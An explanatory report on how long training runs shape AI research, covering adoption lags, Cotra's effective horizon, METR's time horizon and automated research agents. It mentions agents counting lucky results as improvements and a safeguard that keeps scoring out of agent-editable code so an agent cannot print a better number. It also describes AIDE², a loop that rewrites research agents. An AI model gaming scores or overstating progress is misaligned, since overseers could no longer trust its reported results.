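Better experiments would fix these problems, but someone has to be willing to run them. Inventors have a reason to test their own technique, while other groups get little credit for repeating the test if they find nothing new. None of the modifications in Zhao and colleagues' study appeared in Narang's, so some went years without a comparison of this kind. Compute limited even Zhao's study. Each 3-billion-parameter run took about three days on 16 chips, and the team trained only 13 of its 20 configurations at that size. It could not test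 claims about models hundreds of times larger.

### From publication to a frontier model

Another way to measure the delay is to see how long developers took to put a published technique into a leading model. Barnett gives dates for the 36 innovations in his list and for the reports on Llama 3 (July 23, 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 27, 2024). The lags below are calculated from those dates.

| Technique | Published | Model | Lag |
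|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | August 2015 | Llama 3 | 8.9 years |
| AdamW | November 2017 | Llama 3 | 6.7 years |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Llama 3 | 4.8 years |
| Rotary position embedding, which encodes word order | February 2021 | Llama 3 | 3.5 years |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | Llama 3 | 2.3 years |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | May 2023 | Llama 3 | 14 months |
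| FP8-LM, a method of training with 8-bit numbers | October 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 months |

The median lag is 3.4 years for the 24 innovations in Llama 3 and 2.4 years for the 17 in DeepSeek-V3. Both medians overstate the time to first use. Meta had already used RMSNorm and rotary position embedding in the first LLaMA model in February 2023, about 17 months before the Llama 3 report. Developers also choose a model's design months before they publish a report on it.

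The list leaves out techniques that developers tried and rejected, and good ones that they had not yet adopted. Suppose developers will eventually adopt 20 of 100 published techniques, ten after two years and ten after eight. A list compiled five years after publication would contain only the first ten and show a typical lag of two years.

The same effect makes adoption seem to speed up. A technique from May 2023 can't have a lag longer than 14 months in a model from July 2024, so the shorter lags near the bottom of the table aren't evidence that the field now learns faster.

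### Do laboratories learn faster than the public literature?

Large developers probably settle many questions sooner than outsiders do, though they publish too little for anyone to measure the difference. They can compare techniques in one codebase against one well-tuned baseline and test the promising ones at larger scale, as Microsoft AI did with its ladder of models. They also have the resources to look for gains that grow with scale, which small groups may miss.

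Barnett's dates give some indirect evidence. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and their median lag was about six months, compared with 3.2 years for the other 12. But these lags don't measure how long DeepSeek took to become convinced that a technique worked. For example, it introduced multi-head latent attention in the DeepSeek-V2 report, when the technique was already in a finished model.

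Much of the public literature also comes from companies, which developed 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations. Outsiders therefore often learn about pretraining from what a company chose to publish after running its own tests. Secrecy also slows the companies, because they may use their own compute to test a technique that a competitor has already found to fail.

Laboratories with more compute still made Kaplan's mistake. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on too little text for its size before Hoffmann's team, also at DeepMind, discovered the error.

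## Does a long wait for results make AI research a long-horizon task?

A long wait for results does not by itself make AI research a long-horizon task. In the forecasts that made horizons important, a task's horizon is the amount of data a model processes before it gets useful feedback, and a model processes nothing while it waits for a training run. Long runs do limit how many real results an AI can learn from, because each one takes a lot of calendar time and compute.

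### Cotra's effective horizon

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate depends on how much training data the model needs, which depends on how quickly its task gives feedback. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a model and needs data to determine which changes helped.

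Cotra's effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her full definition, under which the horizon can be longer because feedback is rare or noisy, an action's consequences take a long time to play out, or some situations are rare but important.

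She measured the horizon in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, which for reading is three or four words, according to Epoch AI. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Cotra's value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model uses per subjective second | About 10¹⁶ for a transformative model |
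| H | Effective horizon, in subjective seconds | 1 to 1 billion |
| P | Number of parameters | About 3 × 10¹⁴ for a transformative model |
| K and α | Constants that relate model size to the amount of data needed | 1,700 and 0.8 in her worked example |

K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data the model needs. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many horizons' worth. The horizon, H, multiplies this number, so doubling it doubles the compute.

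Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. A person needs several hours to learn to play well, and she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The number of horizons is

1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

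and the training compute is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cotra rounded this to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The calculation in her document uses 10¹¹ as the number of parameters. This is probably a mistake, because it would give 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times her answer.

In this example, the model plays for 65 billion subjective hours, or about 7.4 million years. If one subjective minute of play were enough to tell a better learner from a worse one, the cost would fall to less than $4 million.

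### Why the horizon could be a second or several years

Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divided this range into three bands. According to Epoch AI's summary, she put a combined 65 percent of her weight on these bands and the other 35 percent on estimates made in other ways.

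| Band | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 20% |

Her main argument for a long horizon comes from evolution. She thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and gradient descent is far less efficient. DeepMind trained its StarCraft player, AlphaStar, on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI trained its Dota 2 player on 7,000, while human professionals train for a few years. Developers would therefore need meta-learning, training a model to be a good learner. Evolution seems to have produced good learners among animals, but each generation lasted months or years. Developers might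 likewise have to let two similar models learn for months of subjective time before they could tell which was better.

She also gave several reasons why researchers might manage with a much shorter horizon. A person who can recognize good work early can reward it immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers can probably add large ones.

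The part of a task that needs a long horizon may also be simple. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's player, which had a horizon of only about two minutes, beat people because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Most tasks mix short and long horizons, and a small share of very long ones can dominate the average. Cotra illustrated this with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. A fraction q of the training data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains has the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 subjective minutes when q is 0.8, but 4.4 subjective years when q is 0.2, because about 13 percent of the data then has the longest horizon.

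### Waiting is not processing

Applying this to AI research requires converting text into subjective time. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 3,000 years to read the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That is 100 million tokens a year, or about 3.2 per second.

Suppose an AI agent plans an experiment, writes the code, starts a 14-day training run and later reads the logs. If it processes 50,000 tokens in all, it covers

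50,000 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 15,800 subjective seconds ≈ 4.4 subjective hours

The 14 days contain 336 hours, about 77 times as many. The agent needs no compute for the rest of that time, because the program that runs it can stop calling the model until the training run finishes. The token horizon, the amount of text a model processes between an action and its outcome, would be the same if the run took 80 seconds.

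The two measures can also differ in the other direction. The last row of this table assumes a model that writes 100 tokens a second and gets no feedback until it has finished a long program.

| Task | Calendar wait | Tokens processed | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with an 80-second run | 80 seconds, plus the agent's own work | 50,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Experiment with a 14-day run | 14 days, plus the agent's own work | 50,000 | 4.4 hours |
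| Program tested only when complete | 2.8 hours | 1 million | 3.7 days |

Waiting uses tokens if the agent keeps watching. An agent that reads 500 tokens of logs every minute for 14 days processes 10 million tokens, or about 37 subjective days. Reading 500 tokens every six hours takes only 28,000. A simple program can raise an alarm when the loss jumps, so the agent rarely needs to check more often.

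Cotra distinguished subjective time from clock time. She imagined a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few hours of clock time. She also thought that training with very long horizons would take too long without thousands of steps of computation per second.

One of Cotra's reasons for expecting shorter horizons applies directly to long training runs. An agent may only have to act at the start, and the consequences then unfold without it. She expected this to save a lot of compute, because simulating the consequences should take much less than running the agent. In AI research, simulating the consequences means doing the training run, which takes more compute than running the agent.

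### What a long run does limit

If each result takes 14 days and the next experiment depends on it, a laboratory can complete only 26 rounds a year. The delay limits a human researcher as much as an AI. It also limits training an AI on the results of its own research, because reinforcement learning can update the model only after its attempts have been scored. FlowEdit's post-training run made 2,000 updates in about 15 hours. With a 14-day wait for each update, the same number would take 77 years.

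A developer can collect many results at once, but each one uses compute. At 25 percent utilisation, a 14-day run on eight H100s takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the agent designing the experiment processes 50,000 tokens using a model with 35 billion active parameters, like Microsoft AI's, it uses about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The experiment therefore needs roughly 700,000 times as much compute as the agent.

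Cheng and colleagues trained their models on 48,000 mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check with almost no compute. If each problem were instead a 14-day experiment on eight H100s, one attempt at each would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the training compute of Llama 3's largest model. Cotra's formula leaves out this compute because F covers only the model's own calculations.

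Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, a study by three OpenAI researchers, showed how to include it. If a model has N parameters and learns from E interactions with its environment, the total cost is proportional to

(N + Nₑ) × E

where Nₑ is the size of a model that would cost as much to run as the environment does. Their analysis supports a rule of thumb that a model much cheaper than its environment is usually inefficient, at least when training starts from scratch.

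For AI research, the rule suggests using more compute to plan and analyse each experiment. An agent that processed 5 million tokens per experiment would still use less than a thousandth of the run's compute, but its token horizon would grow from 4.4 subjective hours to 18 subjective days. Experiments that use a lot of compute can therefore lengthen the horizon indirectly, by making it worthwhile to think longer about each one.

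### How noise lengthens the horizon

Cotra's definition requires a level of confidence, so noisier results mean a longer horizon. Suppose half of an AI agent's research ideas work, and a change to the agent raises the share to 55 percent. For an outcome that is a success half the time, s² is 0.25, so by the rule of 16(s/d)² runs per recipe, the old and new agents each need this many attempts:

16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600

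At 50,000 tokens per attempt, the two agents together process 160 million tokens, or 1.6 subjective years.

This assumes that someone knows for certain which ideas worked. An agent that runs each experiment only once will misjudge many of them. Bouthillier and colleagues' single-run researcher accepted 10 percent of useless changes and 25 percent of real improvements. At those rates, the old agent would appear to succeed 17.5 percent of the time and the new one 18.25 percent. Telling them apart would take about 42,000 attempts by each agent, or 42 subjective years.

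Repeating each experiment makes its result more reliable. The repeats take more chip time but add almost no tokens, because a short program can average 16 runs and give the agent one number. A developer can therefore deal with noise by running more repeats per idea or by testing more ideas, and only testing more ideas lengthens the token horizon.

### Objections to the definition

The horizon depends on how large a change one wants to detect. If the new agent succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 55 percent, 400 attempts by each version would be enough, and the horizon would be a quarter as long. Cotra's definition doesn't specify the size of the change, so it is better for comparing tasks than for giving any one of them an exact horizon.

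One reader of Cotra's draft was confused about the units. The definition describes an amount of data, Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, and the formula seems to need subjective seconds per training example. Converting between these units assumes that a model's data can be matched to seconds of human experience. This is reasonable for text but much harder to justify for a table of losses, which a person might scan in seconds or study all afternoon.

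Another reader asked why the amount of training data should double when the horizon doubles. Cotra agreed that the form of the relationship was very uncertain and said this uncertainty had probably led her to put more weight on short horizons. But she still expected a linear relationship in simple artificial cases. For example, she predicted that inserting a blank screen between every two frames of an Atari game would double the compute needed for training.

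Her example also helps explain why waiting matters so little. A blank frame takes as much processing as any other. Similarly, an agent that rereads a log every minute has to process it each time, even if nothing has changed. If the agent is switched off until the run ends, it avoids that processing.

### Tests of the idea

Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon with a simple task. A model labelled pictures of handwritten digits and got a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Each picture was unrelated to the one before, so an answer affected only its own reward.

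The researchers then changed the discount rate, which controls how far into the future rewards count toward an action's credit, so that the learning method treated answers as if they had delayed consequences. With a horizon of one, each answer got credit only for its own reward, but with a horizon of 256, it also got credit for many later rewards that it hadn't caused. The random successes and failures of those later answers made the updates noisier.

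They showed that the variance of the updates should be roughly

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where h is the horizon. Σ is the noise from the task itself, and Π measures the noise from crediting the wrong answers. When h is 1, the bracket is zero. For long horizons, it is almost equal to h.

Averaging over more examples cancels extra noise, so the number of examples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon h. The experiments matched this closely at longer horizons, but the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At very short horizons, the number of examples needed fell as h grew. The researchers suspected that poorly chosen settings caused this drop.

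In Cotra's framework, this means that a longer horizon multiplies only part of the training a task needs. If a hypothetical task needed 1 million examples plus 10,000 for every step of the horizon, going from 1 step to 100 would only about double the total, while going from 100 to 1,000 would multiply it by 5.5. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough for the fixed part to become negligible.

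The horizon in this experiment is a number of steps, and the calculation is the same whether a step takes a microsecond or two weeks. Assigning credit is also harder in this experiment than it often is in AI research, where a log shows exactly which settings produced which loss. It gets harder in AI research when a choice made early in a project affects results dozens of experiments later.

The digit task leaves out other difficulties, including the need to explore. It also gives a reward at every step, while many tasks give one only at the end. *h1 (2025)* analyses a simplified model in which a chain of steps earns a reward only if every step is right. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 35 percent of the time and a 50-step task 0.5 percent. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Under the paper's assumptions, starting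 with short tasks and gradually lengthening them makes this growth polynomial.

Language-model agents have shown the same difficulty in experiments. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text simulation. The model succeeded on 76.7 percent of tasks that needed at most four steps and 53.5 percent of those that needed more than seven. During training, more than 73 percent of attempts gave no learning signal, because the model got no reward for finishing only part of a task. Rewarding milestones within a task raised the share of useful attempts from 23.7 to 82 percent.

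In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web-browsing agents allowed up to 20 steps learned more slowly than agents with shorter limits but ended up doing better on complicated sites that required exploring.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that dividing a policy, the rule that chooses actions, into levels can help because each level has a simpler job than a single policy would. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) concludes that no single multiplier based on length describes how noisy training becomes, because the noise also depends on the model's behaviour and on how the training method estimates what each attempt should have scored.

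These results support Cotra's view that long tasks can be much harder to learn, but they don't support a simple rule for how much harder. Length here means the number of steps, so the results give no reason to think that a slow step is harder to learn from than a quick one.

### Can anyone measure a task's horizon?

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked whether one could use a task's horizon to forecast how much training compute it needs. He contrasted balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. Taken literally, these horizons could differ by a factor of up to 100 million, but he doubted that the training compute would differ by nearly that much.

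His first reason was that developers rarely train a model directly on the long task. They can pretrain it on next-token prediction, which gives feedback after every token, and then train it on a small amount of data with longer horizons. He suggested estimating the compute for each stage separately, but had not tested this.

He also thought that horizons were very hard to measure. Researchers can fit scaling laws for the task, but even OpenAI had made mistakes in fitting them for ordinary language models. They can also reason from how long feedback takes, but this probably overestimates the horizon. Someone learning to run a company gets useful feedback from a meeting or a sales call long before the annual results, and nobody knows how to divide the job into such parts or how much each one matters.

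Villalobos called his evidence weak, but he thought it more likely than not that the amount of data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. He also suggested leaning towards shorter horizons, because researchers had already turned many long tasks into shorter ones.

AI research is easier to divide into shorter parts than running a company is. Researchers get early feedback on a long run from its loss curve and from small models, so the horizon for learning to debug or forecast a run is much shorter than the run. They have fewer sources of early feedback on whether a whole research direction was worth pursuing.

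### METR's time horizon is a different measure

METR uses "horizon" to describe what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes how much data it takes to train one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. AI Futures Project notes that its own use of the word comes mainly from the work of the researcher Richard Ngo, not from Cotra.

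The team had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then fitted the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the model succeeds about 12 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long as its horizon.

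METR explained in January 2026 that the time horizon is the amount of serial human labour a model can replace, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people. By this description, time spent waiting for results while nobody works should not count toward the time horizon.

The timings are less clear-cut because they cover whole attempts, including any time people spent waiting for training runs. The 2025 suite included seven machine learning research tasks, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. To pass, a model had to match the average score of people whose attempts lasted seven to nine hours. The longest tasks in the suite took 30 hours, too short to include a two-week run.

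For an experiment with two hours of preparation, a 14-day run and two hours of analysis, the measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Length |
|---|---|
| Turnaround time of the run | 14 days |
| Token horizon, at 50,000 tokens | 4.4 subjective hours |
| Human time, counting only work | 4 hours |
| Human time, counting the wait as well | 340 hours |

METR counts 167 working hours as a month, so including the wait would turn four hours of work into a two-month task. A model that could do those four hours of work would probably manage the experiment if it kept good notes and restarted correctly when the run ended.

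The two kinds of horizon may still be related. AI Futures Project argues that models do badly on long tasks partly because developers can't give them enough practice. For example, a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play. Long experiments are also hard to practise on, but mainly because they use so many chips and take so much calendar time. An AI would therefore have to learn most of its research skills from quick experiments, and its performance on long ones would depend on how well those skills carried over.

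## What have AI agents achieved when experiments take minutes or hours?

AI agents have chosen their own experiments and improved the training of small models when they had training code they could edit, a numerical score and results within minutes or hours. An agent here is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with tools for reading files, changing code and starting jobs. Most of the gains came from tuning settings and combining known techniques. Like human researchers, agents can mistake a lucky result for progress or wrongly assume that a small-scale result will hold at larger scale.

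### One pass through the loop

The simplest published version is Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, a small program for experimenting overnight on a single GPU. One pass goes like this:

1. The agent reads a text file of instructions, which a person wrote, and the current training code.
2. It chooses a change and edits the code. It may alter the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size or any other hyperparameter, but not the separate file that prepares the data and measures the result.
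3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. It reads one number, the model's loss on held-out text.
5. If the loss fell, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

The loss is in bits per byte of text. Unlike loss per token, this measure doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so the agent can change the vocabulary and still compare results.

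Every run gets the same five minutes, excluding startup and compilation, so a change can improve the result by teaching the model more from each token or by processing more tokens in that time. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and 100 a night. He notes that the best recipe depends on the hardware, so people with different chips can't compare results.

### Karpathy's 700 changes

In one overnight session, Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. In March 2026, he reported that an agent had spent two days tuning a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, or 3 percent. Only 576 five-minute runs fit back to back in two days, so some of the 700 must have been shorter, crashed early or run in parallel.

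Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which Fortune (2026) describes as still fairly small. The time needed to match GPT-2 on his nanochat leaderboard fell 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had already tuned this code by hand for months.

The larger run is a better test than the 700 small ones, because there is no reason to expect a change that helped the small model by luck to help again. It shows that the 20 changes help when combined, but not that each of them contributes. It also tests only one modest increase in model size.

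Some of the changes the agent kept had certainly helped only by luck. In an early session, it listed changing the random seed from 42 to 137 as an improvement. Karpathy tried that seed again in a later session and it didn't help, nor did a longer warm-up period that had looked useful before.

Critics called the method hyperparameter tuning under a new name. Karpathy replied that the agent learns from each result before choosing the next experiment and can rewrite any part of the code. He accepted that it tends to tune hyperparameters unless told otherwise. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he argues that researchers should take themselves out of the loop, but only in areas with objective metrics.

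### What three percentages measure

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the loop on three tasks. Several agents worked in parallel, each responsible for one part of the training recipe, such as the optimizer or the data. They shared a log of every hypothesis, code change, score and crash. The agents submitted 1,197 trials, and no person chose, edited or repaired any of them during the search.

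| Task | What the score measures | Start | Best | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, 900 trials | Loss in bits per byte, for a model of at most 16 MB trained within ten minutes on eight H100s | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12, 200 trials | CORE test score after pretraining within a fixed time | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96, 97 trials | Seconds to train an image classifier to 96 percent accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% |

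The percentages can't be ranked against one another. Parameter Golf started from a strong public competition entry, and much of its loss is irreducible, so 0.81 percent may be more progress than it seems. NanoChat-D12 started from the ordinary recipe for a small model, which left far more room for improvement, and its best score is still below GPT-2's 0.2565.

While improving NanoChat, one agent found that the model computed attention by a slow method and switched it to a faster one. Training then finished early, and later trials used the spare time to train on more tokens. The agents already knew both techniques. Ning and colleagues write that the agents combined known methods and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer.

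Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement that the agents kept, while 592 ran properly but didn't help, and 560 broke a rule or failed, for example by crashing, running out of time, exceeding the size limit or missing the accuracy target. The log recorded the reason for each failure so that later agents could read it. In a comparison on Parameter Golf, with 200 trials per arrangement, specialists who could read the log lowered the loss by 0.73 percent, compared with 0.33 percent for specialists who couldn't. Ten identical agents with the log lowered it by 0.60 percent, and a single agent by 0.52 percent. Each arrangement ran only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

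Ning and colleagues say the loop requires quick, affordable results, because a result has to arrive early enough to influence the next proposals, so they capped or shortened every expensive phase. They also kept the scoring outside the code that agents could edit, so an agent couldn't raise its score by printing a better number.

Training time was only part of the wait between results. A lone agent on Parameter Golf completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 27 minutes, although training was limited to ten minutes. Ten specialist agents together completed 18.15 an hour, about eight times as many rather than ten, because they competed for the same chips and queue. The team needed about 11 hours for 200 trials, and the lone agent needed 88.

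All three tasks use models that train in minutes on at most one machine. The starting time for the image task comes from ten seeds, but the NanoChat baseline comes from a single run. The reported gains are based on the best score from each search, which tends to overstate small gains such as the 0.81 percent.

### Agents on the speedrun leaderboard

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison with people, who have worked on the same problem since 2024. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published in 2025, tested whether language models could reproduce the speedrun's past records. The models struggled even with detailed hints.

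By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded every record by how unusual its idea was, and rated all four as shallow or moderate. One agent fused two calculations so that they ran faster on the chips, and another found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

By METR's count, shallow and moderate changes produced about 21-fold of the competition's total 31-fold speedup. The four agent records resemble recent human ones and are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. METR can't tell how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed, and the models' training data may have included relevant ideas.

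In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described a bigger effort on a track that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. The roughly 10,000 runs mentioned earlier came from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which used about 14,000 H200-hours in two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human recipe. In Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, Claude Fable 5's best attempt took 2,726 steps, 8.8 percent fewer than that human record.

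It is unclear whether agents are cheaper than people at improving the speedrun. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1 percent gain costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It proposed measuring agents by an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the May experiments used $28,000 of compute for a 2 percent gain, or $14,000 per percent, excluding the cost of running the agents. The two figures are hard to compare because METR's excludes the chips that human contestants use, the two tracks differ, and Prime Intellect ran its agents on hardware that would otherwise have been idle.

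### When a lucky result becomes the baseline

An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some that are due to luck. An earlier section counted how many useless changes pass a fixed statistical test, but here the agent's threshold rises each time it keeps a result.

Suppose an agent tries n changes that have no effect at all, and keeps each one that beats the best result so far. The second run has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best yet, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of changes kept is

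1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

For 700 useless changes, this comes to about six. After each one, the agent builds on code that is no better than before and compares later changes with a score that reruns are unlikely to match. If a recipe's true loss is 3.280 but a lucky run recorded 3.276, the agent will usually discard a later change that lowers the true loss to 3.278.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which this matters more than usual, because the agent edits the code of another research agent. The system, AIDE², leaves the language models unchanged and rewrites the program around them that chooses which solution to improve next and what the model remembers. It grades each new version on a set of machine learning and programming tasks, with a fixed dollar budget per task. It then rewrites the best-graded version so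 far, so a version that ranks first by luck becomes the starting point for later ones.

In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and accepted seven of them. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites.

By the formula above, 99 rewrites that changed nothing would produce about four acceptances, so the number accepted is weak evidence that the system was improving. The timing is better evidence, because chance acceptances become rarer as a run goes on. Chance would produce an average of about 1.5 after the first 20 rewrites, and the main run had five.

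Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose them, with three to ten seeds per task. The final version matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all four. These runs confirm that the agent improved overall, but they don't show that every rewrite helped. The version accepted at step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of tasks used for grading, but a rewrite wrongly accepted after step 47 could also explain it.

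They also had one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It kept finding improvements that were accepted, but they couldn't tell whether it did the job better than the human-engineered agent, because both loops were noisy and running more seeds cost too much.

Agents can deal with noise if they measure it first. In its 18-model comparison, Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself, and these attempts cluster near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent also found that the loss changes a little even when a recipe is repeated with the same seed. This change is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can detect smaller gains by comparing recipes on the same seed. Measuring noise didn't necessarily cause the better results, since a more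 capable model may be more likely both to measure noise and to rank high.

### Small-scale choices at a larger scale

Most of these loops stay at one model size, so their agents don't need to check whether earlier results still hold at another. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows a single agent through several model sizes as it worked on designing an unusual image-recognition model, starting with small image sets such as CIFAR-10 and ending with the much larger ImageNet-1K.

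The project took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one change at a time. The median run lasted 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. The agent finished around 130 runs of at least five minutes, or one every 13 hours on average, so long runs, queues and pauses between phases must have taken most of the calendar time. At first the agent kept checking whether its jobs had finished, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to make it stop after submitting a job and resume when the result was ready.

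One early idea produced about 80 percent of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10. After a few more quick gains, the agent ran dozens of experiments without much progress. It began improving again after the team gave it access to research papers and let it change the model's code more freely. Several things changed at once, so it's unclear from the study which one helped.

The agent's final design was strong for its size on the small tasks, but on ImageNet-1K it was usable and well short of the best. Safdar and Saadeldin observed "anti-transfer" between scales, in which choices carried over from a small task hurt the model on a larger one. When the project moved to a harder dataset and a bigger model, the researchers prompted the agent to re-tune the training recipe.

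The agent needed prompting partly because of its rules. For each new idea, the loop compares one new run with the current best design. It has no step for revisiting a setting accepted 40 experiments earlier, even if the reason for accepting it has disappeared. Testing one idea at a time also favours small, safe steps over changes that would make the model worse before making it better. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest re-testing earlier choices after each change of scale, but haven't tried it.

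The study covers one agent working on one problem, and the loop accepts or rejects each idea based on a single result. The agent made about 130 substantial runs to test 100 ideas, so it could rarely repeat a run with a different seed.

Safdar and Saadeldin made their agent reread its own research log at the start of each session. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such experience helps. Five agents worked through series of related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or predicting a column of a table, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and another started from scratch each time.

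The experienced copies found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions were on average 24 points ahead on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Most comparisons used one pair of runs. For the one agent that Qin and colleagues tested three times, final gains varied by up to 0.75 points, about as much as most of the final differences.

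### Post-training, where each result takes longer

Wasted runs mattered little for most of the agents described so far. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, June 2026), a report from Amazon, describes agents post-training a 30-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles in a public competition. Averaging away the noise over repeated runs is practical at the speedrun's size but not here, because each repeat is a full training run lasting hours or days.

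The campaign ran only four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents worked in parallel. One trained the unchanged recipe to measure how much results varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Another agent then summarized the results, and another wrote the plan for the next round. Unlike in Karpathy's loop or AIDE², a winning recipe never replaced the starting code. Every round began from the same human-checked version, so a lucky result could influence the plan but not become the baseline.

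The agents had two scores for each model, one from an internal test and one from the competition's public leaderboard. In the early rounds, they looked for the weakest type of puzzle on the internal test and added training data for it. Scores on equation puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, and the overall internal score reached a record 0.93 to 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

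The planning agent concluded that the internal test no longer predicted the leaderboard score. It stopped asking for higher internal scores and instead requested changes that might lower them but raise the leaderboard score, such as reducing the share of over-represented puzzle types in the training data. The final model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87.

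Shi and colleagues regard the change of plan as the agents' discovery, but people had written a fixed rule that the leaderboard was the authority and that a gap between the two scores was a warning. The agents did well to act on the warning, though Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had no comparable rule for when to doubt an earlier result. The agents also saw the leaderboard score after every round, so the final score of 0.86 isn't a fully independent check.

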